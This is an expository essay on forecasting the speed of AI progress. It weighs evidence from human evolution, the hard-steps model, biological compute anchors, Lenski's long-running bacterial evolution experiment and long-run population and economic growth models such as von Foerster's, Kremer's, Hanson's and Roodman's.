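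Two experiments offer partial evidence. In 1959 the geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding Siberian foxes for tameness. Within about 45 years their cubs could follow human pointing as well as puppies can, although nobody had selected for that. In 2024 Edwin van Leeuwen and colleagues reported that none of 66 chimpanzees at a Zambian sanctuary worked out how to use a puzzle box in three months, but that 14 learned once trained chimpanzees showed them how. Neither result comes close to a culture in which each generation improves on the last. Still, they suggest that selection can change social skills quickly and that chimpanzees can learn from each other what they fail to invent, which makes a yes somewhat more likely.

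AI researchers have missed good ideas too. Many dismissed neural networks after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert's 1969 book *Perceptrons* described the limits of early versions. Ngo adds that developers leave the details of a neural network to an automatic training process they understand poorly, which makes it easier to overlook an important improvement. If an idea works better with more computing power, finding it late would also make the jump larger. However, people can fill in for the skills an AI lacks, whereas an animal must survive with only its own. An incomplete AI can therefore be very useful, which favours Christiano's gradual picture even if particular abilities arrive in jumps.

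### Better brains or accumulated knowledge

In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues that humans became dominant mainly through knowledge that builds up over generations, and much less through the cleverness of individuals. One of his examples is the expedition of Robert Burke and William Wills, who ran short of food in the Australian interior in 1861. Aboriginal people there ate a fern called nardoo, which is harmful unless prepared carefully. Burke and Wills were as intelligent as the people around them, but they did not know all the steps for preparing nardoo. They ate it only partly prepared, grew weaker and died.

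The economist Robin Hanson took a similar view in a 2008 debate with Yudkowsky. He argued that the crucial change came when human ancestors could copy each other's useful practices, so that innovations could accumulate. He expected AI to advance in the same way, with many contributors building on each other's work and no single system getting far ahead.

Population size further widens the gap between the species. There are about 8 billion humans and at most a few hundred thousand chimpanzees, and humans can also learn from people who died centuries ago. Comparing a spacecraft with a stone for cracking nuts is therefore a poor way to measure the difference between a human brain and a chimpanzee brain. A contributor to the forum thread *Any rebuttals of Christiano and AI Impacts on takeoff speeds* also distinguishes what a mind could learn from what it has learned. Early humans may have had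 nearly the same potential as modern humans but far fewer of the skills needed in a world full of tools.

But culture can't be the whole explanation, because apes raised among people absorb little of it. Kanzi, a bonobo at an American research centre, learned a few hundred symbols and followed spoken requests about as well as a two-year-old child, but he never learned to read books or do algebra. Yudkowsky argues that even if chimpanzees could transfer skills directly from brain to brain, they would probably never understand linear algebra. The step from apes to humans required both a suitable brain and accumulated knowledge, so we can't attribute a fixed share of it to each.

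If accumulated knowledge explains most of the step from apes to humans, language models have already had much of the benefit, because they learn from text that human culture produced. Developers can also make as many exact copies of a trained model as their hardware allows, avoiding the copying errors that limit culture in animals. Since language models started with text from a rich culture, they can't make rapid progress in the future through a sudden transition from almost no culture to a rich one.

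Yudkowsky considers this objection and doubts that humans have captured most of the possible gain from sharing knowledge. People pass on skills slowly and imperfectly, and Einstein's students did not become his equals. Thousands of copies of an expert AI that pooled everything they learned might achieve far more than thousands of human experts. He accepts that the first 1 per cent of sharing could bring most of the benefit, but asks why the printing press then seems to have helped civilisation so much when people could already write.

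A thousand copies of a model start with no more knowledge than a single copy. To benefit as Yudkowsky imagines, they would have to discover things not in their training data, then check and share them.

### The "sharp left turn" and learning within a lifetime

In 2022 Nate Soares of MIRI introduced the term "sharp left turn" for a leap he expects in AI. At some point, he predicts, a system's abilities will begin to generalise far beyond the tasks it trained on, and it will master several sciences at about the same time. His precedent is the human mind, which evolved on the savannah and turned out to be able to do physics. (He also predicts that methods for controlling the system would fail to generalise along with its abilities, which is a separate claim.)

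The AI researcher Quintin Pope replies in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023) that the human leap had a specific cause that AI development lacks. Nearly everything most animals learn is lost when they die. Only their genes pass to the next generation, and those change very slowly. Pope supposes that a brain makes two small updates a second, or about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, while genetic evolution makes one. If culture preserves one part in 10,000 of what a generation learns, knowledge accumulates about 100,000 times as fast as genetic change.

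The figures are only illustrative, because a brain update is very different from a generation of natural selection, which acts on many genes in many individuals at once. But even if Pope overestimates the gap a thousandfold, culture would still be a hundred times faster. A more awkward problem is that the archaeological record shows human ancestors making stone handaxes to much the same pattern for over a million years. Some ability to pass on knowledge evidently wasn't enough for rapid progress, and Pope's calculation doesn't explain what was missing.

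In AI, developers use most of the computing power for a new system to train one large model, and they keep the result. They often train each new model from scratch, but if each uses ten times as much computing power as the last, all the earlier ones together used only about 11 per cent as much as the newest. Recovering all of that would help only slightly. Researchers have also built systems in which one learning process runs inside another, loosely like learning within evolution. Pope cites a method that gave the inner process 10 to 40 times as much computing power as the outer one, and a later study in which performance stayed about the same after almost all of the inner process was removed.

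AI still discards some learning. A model can learn from what it reads and tries during a task, but its weights, the numbers that store its training, usually stay the same, so the lesson is lost unless someone saves it. In October 2025 Sam Altman said that OpenAI's service for developers was processing 6 billion tokens (words or parts of words) a minute. At that rate, it would process about 200 times as many tokens in a year as the 15 trillion Meta used to train its Llama 3 models in 2024. Retaining the useful lessons from this text could speed up progress, but much of the text is probably repetitive, and a factor of 200 is far below Pope's 100,000.

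Pope still thinks a fast takeoff is possible, because AI systems could take over AI research or collect their own training data, for instance by running biological experiments and learning from the results. He expects either process to be less abrupt than the step from apes to humans, and easier to study in advance, because current systems already do both to some extent. If he is right, the case for an intelligence explosion has to rest on evidence about those feedback loops, since human evolution didn't have them.

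### What AI's record since 2022 suggests

OpenAI predicted some aspects of GPT-4's performance from models that used 1,000 to 10,000 times less computing power, which fits Christiano's expectation of gradual progress. But some abilities seemed to appear suddenly as models grew. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues described many tasks on which smaller models did little better than chance and larger ones did much better.

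A year later, Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued that many of these jumps came from how the answers were scored. Suppose a model has to produce a ten-digit number. If it gets each digit right 50 per cent of the time, it produces the correct number about once in a thousand attempts. At 80 per cent per digit it succeeds 11 per cent of the time, and at 95 per cent it succeeds 60 per cent of the time. If only fully correct numbers count, steady improvement on each digit looks like a sudden jump.

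The leap may still matter, because someone who needs the number needs all ten digits. Alexander explains Yudkowsky's view that progress can be smooth on a measure people identify afterwards but sudden on the measures they care about. If an AI's effective IQ tripled every year, hardly anyone would notice the rise from 5 to 15, but the rise from 66 to 200 would transform society.

Reasoning training, which OpenAI introduced with o1 in September 2024, was a fairly simple change that brought a large gain. OpenAI reported that o1 solved 74 per cent of the problems on a qualifying exam for the US mathematical olympiad, while GPT-4o, released four months earlier, solved 12 per cent. Researchers had shown in early 2022 that models often do better when they write out their reasoning before answering. The field took less than three years to exploit this idea on a large scale, which suggests that it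 is unlikely to overlook a simple improvement for as long as evolution did. The gain was largest in subjects such as mathematics and coding, and the Chinese company DeepSeek published a model with similar mathematics scores four months after o1.

The idea that AI below the human level would be as useless for technology as a chimpanzee fits the record less well. Hundreds of millions of people use AI systems that still make mistakes no competent employee would make. Yudkowsky also argued in 2013 that predicting AI from graphs of computing power was pointless, and that software had always mattered more than hardware. Developers have since gained a great deal by adding computing power. Genewein and colleagues estimate that added computing power accounts for slightly more than half of the growth in effective compute, and better algorithms for the rest.

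At least one forecast about the speed of AI progress favours Yudkowsky. He and Christiano published odds on whether an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Yudkowsky gave it at least 16 per cent and Christiano about 8 per cent. In July 2025, Google DeepMind and OpenAI both announced results at that standard. Both men had thought this unlikely, and Yudkowsky's probability was about twice Christiano's, so the result favours his view by only about two to one.

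Smooth progress so far doesn't refute Yudkowsky, who expects an explosion only once an AI can sustain its own improvement. Christiano expects world output to double within four years, which requires growth of about 19 per cent a year, before it ever doubles in one. That forecast is also untested. Yudkowsky thinks output could still be growing at its ordinary rate when the explosion begins. Economic growth in the years just before AI takes over most AI research would therefore be much better evidence for deciding between their views than anything about chimpanzees.

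## What evolution shows about the difficulty and pace of improvement

Evolution began with the first living cells, and the step from apes to humans took only the last few million years. Some forecasters argue from this whole history that intelligence can't be very hard to build, since evolution produced it without foresight. They also use evolution to study whether a process that improves steadily eventually runs out of improvements to find.

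### If evolution found intelligence, can engineers?

In 1976 the roboticist Hans Moravec compared AI to flight. Birds, bats and insects had shown that heavier-than-air flight was possible long before people managed it, and he thought intelligent animals should give engineers similar confidence about AI. The philosopher David Chalmers later reduced the argument to two premises: evolution produced human intelligence by mechanical means, and if evolution could do that, humans probably can too, before long.

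Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, point out that this assumes evolution didn't need extraordinary luck. We can't easily tell from our own existence whether it did. Suppose that a million planets have life, and that intelligence appears on 900,000 of them if it is easy to evolve but on only one if it is hard. Either way, everyone who asks whether intelligence evolved on their own planet will find that it did, because nobody exists to ask on the planets where it didn't. Since we would make this observation under both hypotheses, it isn't evidence for either.

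Echolocation is different because observers can exist without it. If we thought it equally likely that echolocation evolves on 1 per cent or 100 per cent of planets like ours, finding echolocating bats on Earth would favour the second hypothesis by 100 to 1.

This reasoning relies on the *self-sampling assumption*, that you should reason as if you were a random member of the class of observers. Some philosophers add the *self-indication assumption*, that your existence is evidence for hypotheses that imply more observers. In the example, this favours easy intelligence by 900,000 to 1. But Shulman and Bostrom note that it can outweigh almost any biological evidence to the contrary. It would also make you certain that the universe contains infinitely many observers like you, if you gave that any chance. They therefore look for evidence that holds without the self-indication assumption.

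Animals outside our own line of descent provide some evidence about how hard it is for intelligence to evolve. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny worm-like creature that lived at least 560 million years ago. Octopuses, crows and elephants have since evolved complex learning, memory and tool use separately from us, and our existence did not guarantee that they would. Evolving fairly clever animals from simple nervous systems is therefore probably not extremely hard. But that worm-like ancestor already had neurons, which evolved only once, and no other living species has reached human-level intelligence. Perhaps the final steps to that level are hard, or perhaps the first species to reach it takes over the niche and stops others from following.

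### Carter's hard steps

In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter tried to infer how hard it is for intelligence to evolve from when it appeared on Earth. Humans appeared about 4.5 billion years after the Earth formed, and Carter expected the Earth to stay habitable for about 10 billion years, the lifetime of the Sun. If intelligence typically evolved much faster than that, he reasoned, we should find ourselves on a much younger Earth. A typical time close to the Sun's lifetime would be a coincidence, because evolution and the Sun have little to do with each other. He concluded that intelligence typically takes far longer than the Sun's lifetime to evolve, so nearly all planets become uninhabitable before it appears, and observers find themselves on the few exceptions.

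Carter supposed that evolution had to pass a few "hard steps", each with an expected waiting time longer than the planet's habitable lifetime. Imagine two such steps, each with a tiny, constant chance of happening in any given million years. To succeed, a planet needs the first step in some million-year interval and the second in a later one. Every such pair of intervals is about equally likely, so on successful planets the two dates fall like two points thrown at random onto a line. On average, they land one third and two thirds of the way along. With n hard steps and a habitable lifetime T, the average date of step m is

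**mT/(n + 1)**

a formula that Watson (2025), in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, uses to estimate the number of steps. It doesn't contain the difficulty of any step. If one step became a thousand times less likely, only a thousandth as many planets would succeed, but on those planets the step would still happen at the same average date.

Robin Hanson imagines a person who has one hour to pick five locks by trial and error. The locks take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours on average. In his example of a successful hour, the two easy locks take 18 seconds and 5 minutes, while the three hard ones take 15, 17 and 19 minutes. Nobody could tell from those last three times that the hardest lock is a hundred times harder than the easiest of the three.

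The timing does limit the number of hard steps. Among planets where observers eventually evolve, the share that have them by time t is (t/T)ⁿ. For t = 4.5 billion years, this gives:

| Hard steps | Habitable for 10 billion years | Habitable for 5.6 billion years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 80% |
| 3 | 9% | 52% |
| 7 | 0.4% | 22% |
| 20 | practically 0 | 1% |

Carter's figure of 10 billion years allowed only one or two hard steps. Later models give the Earth only another one to two billion years of habitability, which allows more steps. *Substantial extension of the lifetime of the terrestrial biosphere* (2024) argues for the longer end of that range, which would allow fewer steps than the shorter end.

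Shulman and Bostrom infer that evolution didn't need hundreds of lucky breaks, and that at most one hard step has occurred since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees. If there were five hard steps and the emergence of humans was the last, the chance that any of the other four fell within the past six million years is about 0.5 per cent.

Even so, a single evolutionary step can be arbitrarily improbable. Carter's two candidates were the origin of the genetic code and "the final breakthrough in cerebral development". If he was right about the brain, evolution almost never produces what AI engineers most need to reproduce, and our fossil record would look the same as if that step were likely.

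### A slow planet instead of unlikely steps

Carter could think of no reason why humans should have arrived so late if intelligence were easy to evolve. In *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2024, published in *Science Advances* in 2025), Mills, Macalady and colleagues argue that the Earth could not have supported humans for most of its history. People can't live permanently with less than about 53 to 59 per cent of today's oxygen, and open fires need about 88 per cent. Oxygen settled near its present level only about 400 million years ago, 91 per cent of the way through the Earth's history so far. Intelligence could therefore have evolved fairly soon after conditions allowed it and still have arrived late, without any improbable steps.

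Five popular candidates for hard (very improbable) steps in evolution are the origins of life, oxygen-producing photosynthesis, complex cells, animals and humans. Each seems to have happened only once, which may be because it was improbable. It may also be because the first lineage to make the step filled the niche and shut out later ones, or because other lineages made it and died out without trace.

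For example, the ancestors of algae and plants acquired photosynthesis more than a billion years ago by absorbing a bacterium. Biologists long treated this as a unique event, until they learned that an amoeba called *Paulinella* had done much the same thing about 100 million years ago. Only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known, compared with more than 500,000 species of land plants. If these three had lived and died out a billion years ago, we would probably never have known about them. Mills and colleagues present their account as a testable alternative to Carter's and don't claim to have refuted his.

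In his reply, *Life Without Hard Steps?*, Hanson grants that any one of these steps might have waited for the right environment. But the gaps between the five candidate steps average 0.84 billion years and differ by only a factor of two or three, and the Earth has about as much time left as the average gap. Hard steps would explain this pattern, which Hanson thinks would otherwise be a remarkable coincidence. He adds that if planets like ours commonly produce technological life, something else must explain why we see none. Mills and colleagues answer that astronomers have searched too little of the sky for the lack of detections to be puzzling.

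The even spacing is weaker evidence than it looks, because researchers use it to choose the candidates. Watson, for instance, rules out clusters of early transitions because the model doesn't allow them. He also accepts that conditions on the planet caused long delays. More than a billion years passed between the first complex cells and the first large animals. Once he adds such delays to the model, it implies only two or three hard steps.

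The outcome of this dispute has limited importance for AI, because engineers don't have to wait for oxygen or reinvent photosynthesis or the complex cell. The hard steps that could matter to them are those in the evolution of brains. The timing of that evolution allows for one very improbable step but doesn't show that there was one.

### Evolution's computation as an upper estimate

If evolution didn't need much luck to produce intelligence, engineers could in principle repeat it on a computer. Shulman and Bostrom estimated the computing power this would require. They counted about 10¹⁹ insects, gave each the 100,000 neurons of a fruit fly and multiplied by ten to include other animals, which makes 10²⁵ neurons alive at any time. They concluded that a computer would have to perform between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations per second to simulate a billion years of this within one year. (The inputs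 they list put the lower end nearer 10³⁴.) The fastest supercomputer of the time could perform 10¹⁶. Engineers could avoid much of evolution's waste, such as the contest between parasites and immune systems, but the saving is uncertain and might be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude.

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, used a similar total to forecast when transformative AI would arrive, meaning AI that could make the world economy grow about ten times as fast. She estimated that nervous systems had performed about 10⁴¹ operations over the whole of evolution, and used this "evolution anchor" as a rough upper estimate of the computation needed to train such an AI with 2020 methods. Her other "biological anchors" were lower. One started from the roughly 10²⁴ operations that a human brain performs between birth and adulthood, and others estimated the computation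 needed to train neural networks comparable to a brain. She weighted the anchors, projected how fast computing would get cheaper, spending would rise and algorithms would improve, and arrived at a median date of about 2050.

The evolution anchor is an upper estimate only if Earth's history was fairly typical. If Earth was one lucky planet among trillions, a second run of the same size would almost certainly fail to produce intelligence. Animals also evolved in a physical world that didn't have to be computed, whereas engineers would have to simulate one or find a test that takes less computation.

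Yudkowsky raised a more basic objection in 2021. He argued that evolution, brains and AI training use computation so differently that the amount one of them needs is almost no guide to the amount the others need. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would forecast that human-level AI would arrive once engineers could supply a computer with 20 watts. The computation an AI needs depends on what its designers know, and evolution worked without any such knowledge. He also remarked that forecasters tend to place human-level AI about thirty years ahead, as Cotra had. Holden Karnofsky, who then helped to run Open Philanthropy, replied that the anchors were more useful for setting rough bounds than for picking a date.

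No AI has yet sped up the world economy tenfold, so Cotra's median date is still untested, but one of her assumptions already looks too cautious. She expected better algorithms to halve the computation needed every two to three years, which would reduce it four- to eightfold over six years. At the threefold yearly gain that Genewein and colleagues estimate, the reduction would be about 700-fold. The two rates aren't strictly comparable, because theirs describes the fall in computation needed for things AI can already do, while hers concerned something nobody had achieved. In 2022 Cotra moved her median to about 2040, partly because she had come to think that a less capable AI could be transformative.

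The anchors have held as bounds to date, but only because they are so far apart. Developers had passed 10²⁴ operations by 2023 without producing a transformative AI. Epoch AI estimates that xAI trained its 2025 model Grok 4 with about 5 × 10²⁶, which is 200 trillion times less than the evolution anchor. In the month Grok 4 was released, other companies' models reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. That record supports Yudkowsky's point that forecasters can learn very little from evolution's total computation about when a particular ability will arrive.

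### Bacteria that keep improving

Nobody can rerun the evolution of intelligence, but microbiologists can watch bacteria evolve for tens of thousands of generations. In 1988 Richard Lenski started twelve populations of the gut bacterium *E. coli* from a single strain. Every day, researchers move 1 per cent of each culture into fresh liquid with a small, fixed amount of glucose, and the bacteria go through about 6.6 generations between transfers. Every 500 generations, they freeze samples that they can later revive. They can therefore put evolved bacteria in a flask with their ancestors and measure fitness as the ratio of the two growth rates.

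Fitness rose quickly at first and then more slowly, as it would on the way to a plateau. In 2013 Michael Wiser, Noah Ribeck and Lenski compared two formulas for the slowdown, using data up to generation 50,000. Lenski, Wiser and colleagues (2015), in *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories*, give the best fits, where w is fitness relative to the ancestor and t is the number of generations:

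**With a ceiling: w = 1 + 0.7007t/(t + 4431)**

**Power law: w = (0.00515t + 1)^0.095**

Fitness can never exceed 1.70 on the first curve, but has no limit on the second. (Biologists call the first curve "hyperbolic", although it has nothing to do with hyperbolic growth.) The formulas give these values:

| Generation | With a ceiling | Power law |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.49 | 1.46 |
| 20,000 | 1.57 | 1.55 |
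| 40,000 | 1.63 | 1.66 |
| 60,000 | 1.65 | 1.72 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.70 | 2.25 |

Between generations 10,000 and 40,000 the two curves stay within about 2 per cent of each other, so a good fit to past data is weak evidence for either. Wiser and his colleagues therefore fitted both curves to only the early part of the record, such as the first 20,000 generations, and checked their predictions against the rest. The power law predicted the later improvement accurately, while the curve with a ceiling consistently predicted too little, the same error forecasters make when they fit S-curves to early data.

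The 2015 study then tested both formulas on bacteria that evolved after the first study's data were collected. Lenski and colleagues ran more than 1,100 competitions with samples from nine of the populations. Between generations 50,000 and 60,000, the curve with a ceiling predicted a gain of 0.5 per cent and the power law 1.7 per cent. The actual gain was 2.7 per cent. The power law's prediction was also too low, but chance could explain the difference.

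This is good evidence against a ceiling near 1.70, but a curve that levelled off much higher could fit the same data. Lenski and colleagues claim only that improvement can continue indefinitely "or at least for a long time".

The bacteria's record is an example of growth that keeps slowing but never stops, a third possibility besides a plateau and an explosion. In the equation dA/dt = kA^r, a power law with exponent a has a returns parameter r = 1 − 1/a, which is about −9.5 here. At any point, doubling their fitness takes the bacteria about 1,500 times as many generations as they have already gone through, so someone living through such a slowdown might well call it a plateau.

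Two processes could produce this pattern. A helpful mutation brings a smaller benefit to bacteria that are already fit, and lineages with different helpful mutations compete, so many of those mutations disappear. Some populations also evolved much higher mutation rates, which is the closest the experiment comes to a search that speeds itself up. Their fitness rose faster as a result, but the slowdown across the populations continued.

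The effort behind AI research can grow, whereas the bacteria get the same glucose and the same 6.6 generations every day. If capability followed the same power law in cumulative research effort, and that effort grew tenfold a year, capability would grow exponentially, by about 24 per cent a year. Its growth would slow sharply once effort stopped growing, even if capability had no upper limit.

The experiment also keeps the task fixed, whereas AI developers keep finding new uses for their systems and new ways to train them. Even in Lenski's experiment, one population went beyond the fixed task by evolving the ability to feed on citrate, a chemical that had been in the liquid from the start but that no other population could use. The standard fitness test no longer worked on these bacteria, so the 2015 study excluded them.

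## Accelerating growth in population and economic history

Lenski's bacteria improved more and more slowly, but for much of history the human population and the world economy grew faster as they became larger. Some forecasters expect this acceleration to resume because they think AI would restore what once caused it.

### The population forecast for 13 November 2026

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, collected 24 estimates of world population covering almost two thousand years. Heinz von Foerster, a specialist in cybernetics (the study of feedback and control), and his two co-authors at the University of Illinois summarised them in one formula:

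**N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99**

N is the number of people and t is the date in years. The denominator reaches zero on Friday, 13 November 2026, so N becomes infinite. The exact day was partly a joke, since it is von Foerster's birthday, but the year came from the fit, with a margin of error of five and a half years.

Because the exponent is almost 1, the population doubles whenever the number of remaining years halves. Its growth rate is therefore roughly proportional to its size, which corresponds to a returns parameter r of about 2. Von Foerster and his co-authors thought this made sense for humans because people can talk to each other and form "coalitions" against nature, so a larger population may be better at keeping its members alive. Fruit flies in a bottle, by contrast, compete for food, so crowding slows their growth.

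The formula gives these values, next to modern estimates of the actual population:

| Year | Formula (billions) | Modern estimate (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.17–0.30 |
| 1650 | 0.50 | 0.5 |
| 1800 | 0.83 | 0.9–1.0 |
| 1900 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 27 | 7.9 |

Von Foerster and his co-authors reported that their formula typically deviated from their own data by about 7 per cent, but it gives only a third to a half of the world population that scholars now estimate for the year 1. The demographer Dalkhat Ediev told the Tiroler Tageszeitung that the formula matches exceptionally well from 1600 to about the middle of the twentieth century.

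The formula also forecast well for three decades after 1960. Nautilus' *In 1960, Mathematicians Predicted that Earth's Population Would Reach Infinity* (2026) describes an essay by the economist Javier Birchenall, according to which conventional projections were repeatedly too low in the 1960s and 1970s and hyperbolic growth did better. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, finds that the population was still above the formula's forecast in 1994, halfway to the date. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026) dates the start of the shortfall to around 1993.

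By then the growth rate had been falling for a generation. *Global population growth peaked six decades ago* (Ortiz-Ospina, 2026) reports that it peaked in 1963 at just over 2 per cent a year. The formula implied a rate of about 3 per cent by 1995, but the actual rate that year was about 1.5 per cent.

Demographers call the cause the demographic transition. Death rates fall first, especially among children, and the population surges because families are still large. Births fall later, as parents come to expect their children to survive, more women go to school and take paid work, and contraception spreads. The surge pushed the population above the formula's predictions for a while, so the formula looked good partly for a reason unrelated to larger coalitions. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Popular Science that von Foerster had described the pattern correctly just as it was ending.

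In the predicted year, the world has about 8.3 billion people and a growth rate of 0.83 per cent, according to Statistics Times' *World population* (2026), which uses United Nations projections. The United Nations (2024) expects the population to peak at around 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and decline slightly by 2100. *World Population Prospects 2024* puts the probability of a peak this century at 80 per cent, up from about 30 per cent a decade earlier. The economist Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and his co-author Patrick Norrick expect the peak much sooner, at about 9 billion around 2056, according to the Russian outlet APN.

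### How people, ideas and food formed a loop

In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer explained the acceleration with a model that combines two old observations. One is that a larger population has more people who might think of something useful, and everyone can use a good idea once somebody has had it. If each person is equally likely to have one, technology (A) grows at a percentage rate proportional to population (P):

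**(dA/dt)/A = gP**

The other observation comes from Thomas Malthus. For most of history, when a better plough or crop raised incomes, more children survived, and the population grew until incomes fell back to subsistence. Better technology therefore supported more people instead of richer ones. In the simplest version, population is proportional to technology:

**P = cA**

P then grows at the same percentage rate as A, which is gP, so

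**dP/dt = gP²**

This is hyperbolic growth with r equal to 2, as in von Foerster's fit. If a population of 200 million grows at 0.1 per cent a year, a population of 1 billion grows at 0.5 per cent and one of 3 billion at 1.5 per cent.

Kremer also used a test that didn't depend on fitting a curve through time. Rising seas at the end of the last ice age cut off the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island from the Old World and from each other. If more people produce more ideas, the larger regions should have had more advanced technology by the time Europeans reconnected them, from around 1500 onward. The regions' technology did rank in order of their size, and the people of Flinders Island, the smallest, had died out. But five regions make a small sample, and they also differed in climate and in the plants and animals that people could domesticate.

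The loop broke at the Malthusian step because higher incomes in rich countries no longer lead to more children. Better technology therefore makes people richer without producing more inventors. If the population stays constant, Kremer's equation for technology gives exponential growth at best, and slower than exponential growth if new ideas get harder to find. Countries have compensated by employing a larger share of their people as researchers, but that share can't rise forever.

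AI could reconnect the loop because people can copy software and build more computers. If AI systems could do researchers' work, a richer economy could buy more of them, and they would produce ideas that make it richer still. In the Malthusian step, wealth would then lead to more computers instead of more children. A reader of *1960 the year the singularity was cancelled*, an essay about the broken loop, argues that an AI that can copy itself would stop population from being the main limit on growth.

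The AI "population" could also grow much faster than the human one. Ord expresses the amount of AI labour as computing power multiplied by software efficiency, so a better algorithm enlarges the workforce without new chips. Genewein and colleagues calculate that another decade of recent trends would increase effective compute ten-billion-fold. For every copy of an AI that developers can run today, they could then run more copies than there are people on Earth. This assumes that each copy needs the same computing power as today, and Genewein and colleagues warn that more advanced systems may need far more.

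This argument is better than simply extending a curve because it includes a causal connection and a reason the connection might hold for AI. It still depends on AI replacing human researchers almost completely, and on how much each gain in AI speeds up the next, which we can't learn from the history of human population.

### Hanson's growth modes

The acceleration can be described by a series of exponentials as well as by a hyperbola. In 2000 Robin Hanson found that three successive exponential "growth modes" fitted estimates of world output over the past two million years. The last row of the table assumes that the next transition between modes would be about as large as the previous two.

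| Growth mode | Doubling time | Speed compared with the previous mode |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | – |
| Farming | 909 years | 246 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 144 times |
| Possible next mode | 9 to 16 days | 144 to 246 times |

The 6.3-year doubling time is for industry alone. In Hanson's model, the present economy is still a mixture of farming and industry, so the whole economy grows more slowly. Afflictor's *Are We Nearing A Dramatic Moment In Economic History?* quotes an article that puts the actual doubling time since the Second World War at roughly 15 years.

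Hanson wrote that the record only weakly suggests that a new mode might appear within the next century. Two transitions can't support a much stronger conclusion. The growth curve doesn't show what would cause a third, and AI is a candidate because of what it might do rather than because of when a new mode is expected.

AI Impacts' *Was the industrial revolution a drastic departure from historic trends?* explains that the two descriptions also imply different futures. If growth is hyperbolic, it should already be speeding up again. If it happens in growth modes, it should be slower for now but could suddenly become much faster. Steady growth since 1950 is therefore evidence against a smooth hyperbola but not against another jump.

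### Roodman's random histories

*Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman, 2020) is the most careful attempt to fit a hyperbola. Roodman used gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year, because he considers it a better guide than population to the capacity for innovation. His series begins in 10,000 BCE, when 4 million people each lived on $400 a year in 1990 dollars, for a total of $1.6 billion, and ends in 2019 at $73.6 trillion.

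An ordinary hyperbola follows a single path, but wars, plagues and inventions repeatedly change the course of history. Roodman therefore added random shocks to the equation and let their effects carry forward, so each run produces a different history. In one of the first twenty runs, the economy exploded by 3000 BCE, while in others it still hadn't by 5000 CE.

For histories starting in 10,000 BCE, the median date at which output becomes infinite is 1527. When Roodman started from the actual output of 2019, the median was 2047, with a 95 per cent range of 16 years either way. Davidson notes in *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* that the model gives a 50 per cent chance that growth will reach at least 30 per cent a year by 2043, while standard extrapolations predict growth of about 3 per cent a year or less.

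The narrow range around 2047 is misleading as a forecast because it allows for random shocks and errors in the fitted parameters, but not for the possibility that the equation is wrong. Roodman tested the equation by fitting it to the data before a given date and predicting the next figure. It underestimated growth during the Industrial Revolution, with actual output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 each exceeding more than 90 per cent of the simulated values. It then overestimated later growth, and all four figures since 1990 were lower than predicted. Hanson's growth modes would produce similar errors, since output in a new mode first exceeds the old trend and then settles into steady growth.

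Roodman also found a reason in standard economics why growth might explode. Suppose labour, capital, skills, technology and yearly output all start at 1. Each generation invests enough to raise each of the four inputs by the yearly output at the start of that generation. In the first generation, all four inputs double. Doubling labour, capital and skills together doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, so output rises from 1 to 4. In the next generation, all four inputs triple and output rises ninefold, to 36. One more generation takes it to 1,764. Economists avoided this result for decades by assuming, as Robert Solow did in the 1950s, that technology improves at a fixed rate however much people invest in it.

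Output in this example gets very large but never infinite, because each generation takes time. When Roodman added natural resources that a growing economy uses up, simulated output exploded and then collapsed. He concludes that long-run growth is unstable and could go sharply up or down, and that AI is the most plausible cause of another explosion. He also cites the failure of von Foerster's forecast as a reason for humility.

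### How much the ancient figures can support

Garfinkel (2020) argues in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* that the evidence for a smooth acceleration is much weaker than curves fitted to long-run data suggest. Estimates of ancient population and output are too unreliable to show whether growth sped up gradually or in a few separate jumps. Growth certainly rose around the Industrial Revolution, but that rise alone is enough to make a curve fitted to thousands of years of data show acceleration.

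Many researchers, including Kremer, take their ancient figures from a 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones. In a passage that Roodman quotes, McEvedy and Jones assure readers that they "haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." Even if their estimates were exact, they would not show a steady acceleration:

| Period | Population at start and end (millions) | Average growth per year |
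|---|---|---|
| 5000–1000 BCE | 5 to 50 | 0.06% |
| 1000 BCE–1 CE | 50 to 170 | 0.12% |
| 1–1500 | 170 to 425 | 0.06% |
| 1500–1800 | 425 to 900 | 0.25% |
| 1800–1950 | 900 to 2,500 | 0.68% |

Growth in the fifteen centuries after the year 1 was half as fast as in the thousand years before it, although the population was much larger. Birchenall points out that a forecaster in 200 BCE who extended the trend since the beginning of farming would have expected the world to reach its present population by the year 1000.

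Defenders of the hyperbola can attribute the slowdown to bad luck, such as the Black Death, and Roodman's model allows for such shocks. But if large enough shocks can explain any departure from the curve, data this sparse can hardly provide much evidence against it. The only clear and lasting acceleration in the table begins after 1500, and it could be the late part of a hyperbola, a jump between two growth modes, or a one-off event.

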